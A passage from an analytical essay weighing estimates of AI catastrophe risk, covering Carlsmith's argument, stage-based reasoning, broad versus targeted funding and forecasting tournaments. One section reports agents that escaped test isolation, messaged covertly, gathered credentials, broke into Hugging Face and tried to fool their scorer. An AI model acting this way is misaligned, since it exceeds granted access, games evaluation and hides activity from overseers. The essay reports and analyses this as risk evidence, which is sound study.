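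In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. Moving both of the 40% figures to 57% is enough to double the product. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ran from about 1% to about 40%, and he asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". He also has a more general doubt, close to Cowen's. The picture strikes him as a very specific way for things to go, and he suspects that such visions of the future are usually wrong. But his product is a lower bound even for the kind of catastrophe he describes, because one could happen without all six premises being true. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even if there were no strong incentive to do so. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases like that. He leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people.

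### Stages and routes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI catastrophe, argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that splitting a claim into stages tends to make the estimated probability too low. His example is the election forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance of clearing each, or about 1.6% overall. After Trump had cleared four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two. Prediction markets implied 74%, or about 86% for each.

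Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's main diagnosis, which is that each stage's probability must assume that every earlier stage has succeeded. For example, a candidate who has won several contests is stronger than people thought. Suppose a chain has three steps that all depend on one hidden fact, which is as likely to be true as false. Each step has a 90% chance of success if the fact is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Taken alone, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct probability of all three succeeding is 36.5%, because seeing the first step succeed should make us much more confident about the others. With AI, the hidden fact might be how hard alignment is.

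Carlsmith conditions each probability on the earlier premises, as Yudkowsky demands, so the objection can only be that he set the later ones too low. He concedes that it is hard to imagine fully what one would think if the earlier premises had come true, and that people are reluctant to give any premise a very high number. This reluctance matters more in longer chains. Ten steps at 99% each give a total of about 90%, but someone who never goes above 90% for any step gets at most about 35%. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. That is only mildly reassuring, because he was already used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

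Multiplying is still valid, because if the conditional probabilities are right, so is the product. Trump's success is a single case, and Yudkowsky allows that a low estimate at the start might not have been crazy. Someone who says "20%" without going through the stages is relying on the same steps without showing them. Anyone who thinks Carlsmith's method has misled them should be able to identify the premise to which they gave too low a probability.

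Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, also objects to the argument's structure. He thinks ruin can come about in many ways, while survival requires a long list of things to go right. Tversky and Kahneman give this some support. They warned that people who reason from scenarios judge an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps, such as a plan's success, to be more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. A plan for making AI safe is a chain of this kind, so its backers may overestimate its chance of success for the same reason that readers may overestimate the probability of a doom scenario.

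Counting routes to an outcome can also mislead, because a small overestimate of each route's probability produces a large overestimate of the total, as TFD points out in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*. Ten independent routes at 1% each give a combined risk of 9.6%, while ten at 5% give 40%. TFD adds that people rarely do this calculation. They say that the case for something is disjunctive, meaning that it could happen in any of several ways, and leave the exaggeration unstated. Routes may also depend on the same hidden fact, in which case they tend to be open or closed together. This makes it less likely that at least one is open than if they were independent, whereas a common cause makes a chain of steps that must all happen more likely.

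### One scenario among a hundred

One way to read Cowen's remark about distant possibilities is that there are perhaps a hundred possible futures and doom is only one of them, so its chance is about 1%. Alexander replies in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that this works only if the scenarios are equally likely and equally specific. In his starship example, the aliens might be scientists, or missionaries, or long dead, or in need of uranium, and someone clever enough to think of 200 such possibilities could get the chance that they kill us below 0.5%. He also imagines that the aliens' religion obliges them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilisation every 555 galactic years. That is far narrower than "the aliens want to study us", but each counts as one entry on the list.

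Counting scenarios can also give the opposite result. Someone could divide "the aliens kill all humans" by weapon, motive and date until a hundred entries end in death and only one, "the aliens are friendly", does not. If the probability depends on how many entries are listed, the method adopts as a rule the unpacking effect, which is people's tendency to judge an event more likely when its possible forms are listed separately.

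Any fully described future is extremely unlikely, including the pleasant ones. The overall risk is the combined probability of all the futures that end in catastrophe, however they get there. Carlsmith's chain covers one large group of these futures, so his 5% is no reason to think the overall risk is small, and the detail in his story doesn't make that risk large.

### Evidence on single premises

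In 2021 Carlsmith relied almost entirely on judgement. By the summer of 2026 there was evidence on several of his premises, the most striking of it from the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models being tested for hacking skills, with weaker safeguards than released models, got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI also let outsiders investigate, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had shared more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to join the attack, despite recognising that it lay outside their assigned tasks. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic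 scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, the research group where Wijk and Cotra work, had documented dozens more cases of agents defying their users' or developers' intentions, across all the major AI companies.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) suggests a way to use such findings by separating the argument into claims, for instance that some systems will know whether they are in training or deployment, that some will seek power, and that this will permanently disempower humanity. The July attack is much stronger evidence for some of these claims than for others. The agents planned, divided up work and reasoned about how OpenAI was testing them, which supports much of Carlsmith's first premise. OpenAI trains and deploys agents that work in teams,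 so there is clearly an incentive to build systems that plan. On premise 3, OpenAI's finding that training had reinforced cheating is some evidence that well-behaved systems are hard to build. But the model behind most of the attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the attack doesn't show that such a system would look attractive to deploy.

The attack is evidence both for and against premise 4. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group, which is power-seeking on a small scale. But the damage was far less than $1 trillion. Carlsmith had also expected warning shots before any failure that large, and people's response to them was one of his reasons for giving the premise only 65%. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" and says it is isolating its test systems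 more strictly and spending more on monitoring. If measures like these work, the attack will have lowered the chance of something worse. The company's record before the attack is less encouraging. One of its teams noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the message board.

The attack provides almost no evidence on premise 5, because people found the agents and shut them down, and no break-in could settle premise 6, which concerns what makes the future valuable. Suppose the events of 2026 lead someone to treat the first three premises as certain. Carlsmith's last three figures already assume those premises, so they don't change, and 65% × 40% × 95% is about 25%. That is nearly five times his original estimate, but most of the remaining uncertainty is about steps the attack has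 little bearing on. Someone who concludes that agents will take over because they broke into a company is making the Linda mistake, since the first part of the story makes the rest easier to picture.

### Ten routes to catastrophe

Humility about detailed scenarios seems to favour general remedies over specific ones. Some arithmetic helps here. Suppose that the total risk is 10%, split evenly over ten separate routes, so that each contributes 1%. A targeted programme halves the risk from one route:

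½ × 1% = 0.5 percentage points

A broad programme cuts the risk from every route by a twentieth:

10 × (1/20 × 1%) = 0.5 percentage points

In section 1's notation, halving the risk from one route and cutting the risk from all ten by a twentieth both have a Δp of 0.5 points. If they cost the same, a donor who cares only about catastrophe has no reason to prefer either, even though one is broader. The broad programme's smaller cut isn't necessarily easier to achieve, because it has to be made on all ten routes. Faster vaccine development, for example, might cut the risk from several kinds of pandemic by a twentieth but do nothing about AI.

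Not knowing how the risk is divided among the routes matters less than one might expect. Suppose one route carries a 9.1% risk and the other nine carry 0.1% each. A donor who picks a route blindly and halves its risk has a one-in-ten chance of removing 4.55 percentage points and a nine-in-ten chance of removing 0.05. The expected reduction is 0.5 points, the same as if the risk were split evenly. The donor will probably achieve very little, which some people would count against the gamble. With a 30% chance of picking the riskiest route, the expected reduction rises to 1.4 points. Targeting one route can therefore be worthwhile even for a donor who is usually wrong about which is most dangerous.

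Two other kinds of ignorance do favour broad programmes. First, some routes to catastrophe may be unknown. If they carry half of the 10% risk, each of the ten named routes carries only 0.5%. Halving one of these then removes 0.25 points, while a programme that really does cut every route, including the unknown ones, still removes 0.5. Second, blocking one route may divert the danger to another. An AI system that cannot gain power by hacking, for example, may try persuasion instead. If half of the catastrophes prevented on one route happen anyway by another, the gain again falls to 0.25 points.

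This creates a difficulty for people who share Soares's view. The more routes there are to ruin, the higher the total risk, but the less any narrow fix will reduce it. The number of routes therefore makes AI look more urgent and is also a reason to fund work that covers many of them, such as alignment methods that would remove the motive to seek power, or better monitoring of whatever agents do. Such work is broad within AI but still targeted compared with growth investment.

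### Beckstead's comparison

Beckstead's (2013) talk to effective altruists, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, compared the two kinds of work, though he called his thoughts preliminary. The case for broad work rests largely on history, and he makes it with a story from his thesis, which the EA Forum entry on the subject quotes. Someone in 1500 reads a novel that describes a telephone and decides to help future people talk over long distances. Drafting designs would be pointless because the reader knows almost nothing about how to build one. But the reader could become a teacher, or resist political and religious threats to science, and so help produce people who would know whether telephones were worth having and how to make them.

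Other writers quoted in the entry reach the same conclusion from different examples. Gwern Branwen imagines an Englishman of 1500 who fears the end of the world and spends his life studying the Devil and the Apocalypse instead of contributing to the growth that eventually paid for vaccines and space programmes. Brian Tomasik thinks an altruist in 1800 would almost certainly have picked the wrong specific cause, but might have guessed that peace, good institutions and wisdom would matter.

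These stories are about people who lived centuries before the thing they cared about. Tomasik doubts our ability to pick specific causes "more than a few decades out", but Carlsmith's deadline of 2070 is little more than four decades away. A delay in inventing the telephone or Edison's light bulb would only have meant some years without it. Leaving the work to better-informed successors is a poor plan if the danger may arrive before they do, or may prevent them from existing. And someone who wanted better telephones in 1880 would have done well to work on telephones, because there were already some to study. AI agents are already breaking into companies, so researchers are closer to 1880 than to 1500, at least for the kinds of system that exist now. Beckstead's point still holds for systems that nobody has designed.

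According to the entry, Toby Ord denies that earlier centuries are a fair comparison, because most existential risk today comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the twentieth century. Branwen's Englishman had no man-made extinction risk to work on, so his targeted work was bound to fail, and its failure tells us little about targeted work now. Ord's other reply, the funding gap described in section 1, doesn't depend on the history.

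The stories also benefit from hindsight. Anyone choosing a broad cause in 1500 would have had to guess which one would help science, and many educated people would have guessed the Church.

### Growth has a chain too

In Beckstead's example of a teacher, the benefit depends on a long series of events: the pupils have to learn something they otherwise wouldn't have, some of them or their successors have to advance science, the science has to lead to inventions, and the inventions have to benefit people. People are often less suspicious of growth grants than of nine-part arguments because the grants' supporters leave most of the parts unstated.

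Suppose a grant would fund research on a hardier variety of wheat. In this invented example, there is a 60% chance that nobody else would have paid for the work, a 20% chance that it produces a useful variety, a 50% chance that a seed company brings that variety to market and a 70% chance that farmers plant it widely. Multiplying these gives 4.2%, less than Carlsmith's product for the end of human control. The objections to his method apply here too. The stages may be correlated, since a very good variety will attract both companies and farmers, and the research may do good in a way not listed, perhaps by training a scientist who later works on rice.

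A low overall probability of success doesn't make the grant a bad one. A funder who backs 1,000 such projects can expect about 42 successes, count them, and correct the estimates for the next round. Growth investment has an advantage here because it can be repeated, not because it involves less detail. Nobody can run a thousand trials of whether humanity keeps control of advanced AI, but people can repeat many of the smaller steps in targeted work, such as testing whether a monitoring method catches agents that misbehave.

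Growth's advantage shrinks when someone recommends it as protection against catastrophe. Better harvests then have to make society richer, some of the new wealth has to reach the institutions that deal with dangerous technology, and those institutions have to use it well. The wealth must also improve defences more than it speeds up the dangerous technology. A funder can count wheat varieties, but nobody has a record of how often these later steps succeed.

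## How reliable forecasts of AI and catastrophe have been

Forecasters can build a track record on questions that are settled within a few years, such as whether an AI system will reach gold-medal standard at a mathematics competition, but not on human extinction. If the forecasters who did best on those short-term questions also gave similar estimates of the chance of catastrophe, a donor would have some reason to adopt their figure. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) that it had found no link between accuracy on short-term questions and estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

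### The tournament of 2022

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other dangers, and the rest were *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of accuracy on short-range questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study which found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. That shows skill over months, but the tournament asked about risks up to 2100.

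Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Because forecasts about the end of the century can't be checked in time to pay people for accuracy, the institute offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted the others' forecasts. The idea is that careful people will tend towards the truth, so the best way for participants to predict one another's answers is to work out the truth themselves.

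The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The figures for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The figures for AI come from the full report, as quoted by the blogger titotal in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
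| Humanity goes extinct from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

A catastrophe here means that at least a tenth of the world's population dies within five years, which need not be existential.

The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Knowing about neural networks doesn't help much in estimating the risk from nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement probably comes from different general views of how fragile the world is.

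Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if people had been sifting the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed. They would have had little fear of embarrassment, because the answers wouldn't be known for a long time. As evidence for this explanation, the paper reports that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short range, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. This pattern doesn't prove bias, since someone could honestly expect little to go wrong soon and a great deal later. Some participants gave more mundane explanations. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies in a team that was mostly a dozen anonymous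 usernames.

The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half of the experts dropped out. Experts who agree to spend months discussing human extinction may also worry about it more than those who decline.

The way the institute asked the question mattered even more, at least for the public. It surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up survey, it gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for an estimate in the form "1-in-X". The median fell to one in 30 million. titotal attributes the difference to anchoring, people's tendency when unsure to give estimates close to numbers they have just seen or are used to. An employee of the institute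 expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, many of whom had settled views beforehand, but nobody had tested that.

titotal also describes a mistake that comes from trying to be humble. An imaginary friend, Ed, knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that the Yellowstone supervolcano won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. He therefore says 5%. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so his modesty has made him wrong by a factor of 700. His mistake is a milder version of Alexander's rule that total uncertainty means 50%.

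### Twenty-two people who disagreed

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group, in what it calls an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between opponents. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes 11 "concerned" participants, all experts recommended by people in effective altruism, and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They read, wrote and talked by video for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

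The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate accounted for little of even this small change. Of six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had been paying more attention to AI risk since the release of GPT-4. The institute counted only extinction, or a collapse that left the world's population tiny or destitute for a million years. This excludes a permanent tyranny over billions of people, so both groups' estimates omit some of what people debating AI risk usually mean by an existential catastrophe.

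The $100 million grant in the earlier example removes one part in 100,000 of the risk. Counting only people now alive, it saves 16,000 lives in expectation if the risk is 20% and about 100 if it is 0.12%. However, one sceptic thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

The institute found that misunderstanding was not the main source of the disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The two sides also did not differ mainly about the next few years. They searched for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Based on what the participants said they would conclude from each answer, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical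 pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The sceptics put the chance of such a finding at about 1%. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the institute's research director says the finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, which is still a twentieth of the concerned group's final figure. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did part of what the question describes, but people shut them down.

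Both sides expected AI to surpass people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. The two groups gave similar chances, 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics, that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. Karger takes this to mean that much of the dispute is about timing. That is probably right, but the thousand-year question also included outcomes milder than extinction, so timing cannot explain all of the convergence.

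The two groups' dates reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents when humans arrived, and they were readier to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Cowen and Alexander also disagreed about which reference class to use and how far to trust long arguments. The participants did not settle these disputes in a few dozen hours of discussion about AI.

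### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. That July, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Language models also did better than most participants expected on three *benchmarks*, or standard sets of test questions. On average, the experts had given these four outcomes a 24.6% chance, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

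The superforecasters' four errors were closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones, because all four events depended on how quickly language models improved. If the events had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen.

The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to the whole set of questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute found "overall performance parity" between experts and superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring about as well as a tournament participant at the third percentile.

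The forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Their accuracy offers little reassurance about catastrophes, because a rule that always predicts no catastrophe will be right until one happens.

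The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their views on long-term risk, and found correlations close to zero for AI and for the other dangers. A donor therefore cannot choose between the tournament's 3% and 0.38% based on the forecasters' accuracy so far. Thirty-eight questions over three years are a small sample, and the next large batch comes due in 2030. Before the tournament began, the institute's researchers Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments were "misaligned" with the aim of producing usable forecasts of existential risk, because feedback comes so slowly.

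### The expert panel of 2026

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also regularly surveyed a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked how well the best AI system would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the institute published the answers in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

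A reader cautioned that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved at most one each, but they had solved different ones, for a total of three. GPT-5.2 was therefore a big advance on any single earlier model, but a smaller advance on what AI systems had solved collectively.

The panel was too cautious again in the spring of 2026, when it forecast METR's *time horizon*. This is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs. At an 80% success rate, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR added an Anthropic model with a horizon of 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. Within three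 weeks, the record had made most of the increase the median expert expected by the end of the year.

The same survey asked about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). The institute defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms nearly all professionals at almost every kind of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a human. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the median date for the agreement was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. These answers imply a roughly 40% chance of such agreement by the middle of the century.

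In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely Nick Bostrom was to affirm the existence of AGI by 2050. The median superforecaster said 20.5% and the median AI expert said 46%. The superforecasters seem to have since moved most of the way to the experts' position, while the experts have hardly moved. The comparison is loose, because only five of those experts answered in 2022 and the two questions used different tests. Questions about what a panel will come to believe are also easy to misread. The institute revised its report *Introducing LEAP* after critics found an error in how it presented the answers to one such question.

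Not everyone has underestimated AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines forecasts from 421 people, most of them recruited through a newsletter and its social-media posts. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. Their median forecast for the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. They overestimated AI's performance on one programming benchmark and underestimated it on a test of hacking skill. They expected leading AI companies' combined annual revenue to reach $16 billion, but it reached about $30 billion. Public concern about technology rose much less than they expected.

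Ajeya Cotra, who came third, had a similar record. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had somewhat overestimated progress on benchmarks and greatly underestimated revenue. Among the 421, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. So even among people who knew the subject well, accuracy over one year was little evidence of whose timeline for human-level machines was right.

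### Whether such probabilities can guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They say that if a government restricts people because of a probability, somebody must be able to justify that probability to a sceptic. They know of only three ways to do this, and argue that none works for extinction caused by AI.

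Forecasters can estimate a risk from past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, or from a theory. For AI catastrophe, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but these provide almost no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate, but nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress and politics.

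That leaves personal judgement, and experts' judgements vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.25% or less, and a quarter put it at 12% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' track records could not show which experts to believe, because ordinary scoring barely penalises people who exaggerate small risks.

Their demonstration uses two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F reports each one exactly. G does the same but never goes below a floor of ε, here 1%. Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, the comparison works like this:

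1. The floor matters only for a fraction ε of the events.
2. On those events it worsens G's expected score by an amount of order ε, so the average loss over all events is of order ε².
3. After N forecasts, luck makes the average score vary by about √(0.1/N).
4. F's advantage becomes visible only when √(0.1/N) is well below ε², which requires N to be of order 1/ε⁴.

With a floor of 1%, that is about a hundred million forecasts. The Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, needs about a trillion.

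The arithmetic is sound, but total scores are a poor way to look for this fault. A researcher could instead examine only the forecasts of 1%. If G were right, about 20 of 2,000 such forecasts would come true, but only about 10 would, a noticeable shortfall. By asking thousands of questions about rare events, researchers could therefore find out whether somebody habitually exaggerates small risks. They would still not know whether a person with good judgement about floods and coups also has good judgement about superintelligent AI, so this part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still holds.

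They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring may also push estimates up. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts 0% on something that then happens, so it is safer to lean towards the high end of one's range. The selection effects are plausible, but the point about scoring is weaker. If a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 2% or one in a million, the score rewards an answer of about 1%, which is the average of the two and the figure an expected-value calculation needs.

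Defenders of forecasting reply that policymakers use estimates whether or not anyone writes them down. "Negligible" and "serious" are estimates too, but people take them to mean very different things. Numbers also help show what would change someone's mind. If one person puts the risk at one in a million and another at 10%, each can say how much an AI-assisted attack on the power grid would change their estimate. Karger says in his interview with Rodriguez that debates about AI policy assume the risk is big enough to matter, but hardly anyone states the figure they are starting from. He also admits that researchers don't know how to elicit reliable forecasts of very unlikely events.

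Forecasters can do well on events that look unique. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the community's estimate of the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021 and rose to about 70% by 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. This shows that forecasting can work without a reference class. But those forecasters could watch troops gathering and revise their estimates as news came in, and everyone soon learned the outcome, so their success doesn't show that anyone can tell a 3% chance of extinction from a 0.3% chance.

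A government that rejects a safety programme because the danger is too speculative has still judged that the programme's likely benefit is smaller than its cost. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase existential risk. A reader fairly asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts of existential risk are so unreliable. They can still argue, as Cowen does, that anyone who would limit other people's freedom bears the burden of proof, but that argument is not evidence about the size of the risk.

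Narayanan and Kapoor object to such forecasts only in public policy, and say they may help companies and other private decision makers. But a philanthropist still doesn't know which forecast to use.

### The record on growth

Economists have more practice at forecasting growth than anyone has at forecasting extinction. Karger notes that the Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected predictions of growth, inflation and unemployment since the 1960s, and economists can compare these with what happened. But such forecasts cover only the near future, and investments in growth may take decades to pay off.

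Longer-term forecasts of growth have sometimes failed badly. In 1961 Paul Samuelson's economics textbook, the leading one in America, suggested that Soviet national income might overtake that of the United States as early as 1984. The 1980 edition moved the earliest date to 2002, but the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. American output per person, however, has grown by roughly 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, and extending that trend would usually have worked well over long periods. This fits the tournament, in which extending a trend beat most individual forecasters. Growth is therefore easiest to forecast when nothing disturbs the trend, but both a growth programme and advanced AI are supposed to disturb it.

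Small errors in forecasts of yearly growth become large ones over time. Cowen expects AI to raise growth from about 2% to about 2.5%. After 50 years, an economy growing at 2% is 2.7 times its original size, and one growing at 2.5% is 3.4 times. A forecaster who predicts 2.5% when growth is 2% therefore overestimates the size of the economy by more than a quarter.

Forecasts of particular technologies are more relevant to growth grants, and the tournament's participants were much too optimistic about two green technologies. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecast had been $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In the Forecasting Research Institute's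 results, the experts therefore overestimated carbon capture by a factor of 60, over only two years and for a technology that many governments were subsidising. Two technologies are too few to establish a general bias, but growth advocates cannot assume that useful inventions will arrive when forecast.

Donors to either cause also need to know what difference a grant will make, which a forecast of total growth or total risk doesn't show. They need a *conditional* forecast, meaning a forecast of what will happen if somebody takes a particular step, and even a good one may not isolate the effect of that step. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse, and experts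 still think them inferior to top superforecasters at this. Funders of growth can correct their near-term estimates by repeating grants, as with the wheat varieties, but for effects many decades away, Δp and g are both guesses.

### Speed and danger

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI. The tournament's participants expected slower AI progress than occurred, the expert panel made the same error twice more, and even a group that expected human-level machines very soon underestimated the industry's revenue. The exceptions are a few benchmarks on which well-informed enthusiasts were about right or slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters' 2022 expectations about the speed of AI therefore need revising.

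The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked its panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100, again meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert said 2% if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it could match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Both optimists and pessimists thought that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt.

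Suppose AI progress will either be rapid, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, or not, with a 2% risk. Someone who puts a 20% chance on rapid progress should then estimate the overall risk at 3.6%. If the surprises of the past few years lead them to raise that 20% to 60%, their estimate rises to 6.8%, so tripling the chance of rapid progress less than doubles the estimated risk. The estimate depends just as much on the 2% and the 10%, and nobody has a record of accuracy on either.

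Those two figures depend on whether AI systems will develop dangerous goals, whether they could kill vast numbers of people, and how well society will respond. The participants in the adversarial collaboration disagreed about all three, though they agreed that very powerful AI would probably arrive this century. Winning a mathematics medal is not evidence that an AI system seeks power, and the superforecasters' error about the Olympiad does not show that they were wrong about how hard it would be to exterminate humanity. They may be too relaxed about that as well, but showing this would take separate evidence.

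A low forecast may also assume that people will work hard to prevent the disaster. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if everyone were certain we would deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the forecast risk would be close to zero, but someone would still need to pay for deflection. Some sceptics may likewise give a low figure for AI because they expect governments and companies to respond well. A donor who took that figure as a reason not to fund safety work would be withdrawing some of the effort it assumed.

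The speed of progress more directly affects which grants can help in time. If very capable systems arrive within ten years, a theory of alignment that takes twenty years to develop will come too late, and so will a university reform meant to produce wiser officials. Tests of existing models and better monitoring can be ready sooner. The forecasting record therefore weakens the case for slow projects of both kinds. It also weakens the case for growth as protection against AI in particular, because growth usually takes decades to make institutions richer and better informed.

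## How far to discount an estimate that rests on weak evidence

A donor who has only guesses for Δp and g, and funds the grant with the highest estimated value, should expect it to do less good than estimated, even if each guess is as likely to be too low as too high. The usual correction for this can favour either growth or AI safety, depending on how widely the donor thinks grants differ in value.

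### Why the best-looking grant disappoints

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives the example of three projects that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with random errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, meaning that about two-thirds of them fall between −1 and 1. No single estimate is biased, but the highest of the three will be 0.85 on average. An analyst who picks that project and believes its estimate will therefore be disappointed by an average of 0.85. This tendency for the option that looks best to turn out worse than its estimate is called the *optimiser's curse*.

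In a correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced some of its figures after finding an error in a simulation. The disappointment was still smaller when the true values were further apart, because a project that is much better than the others will usually look best on its merits.

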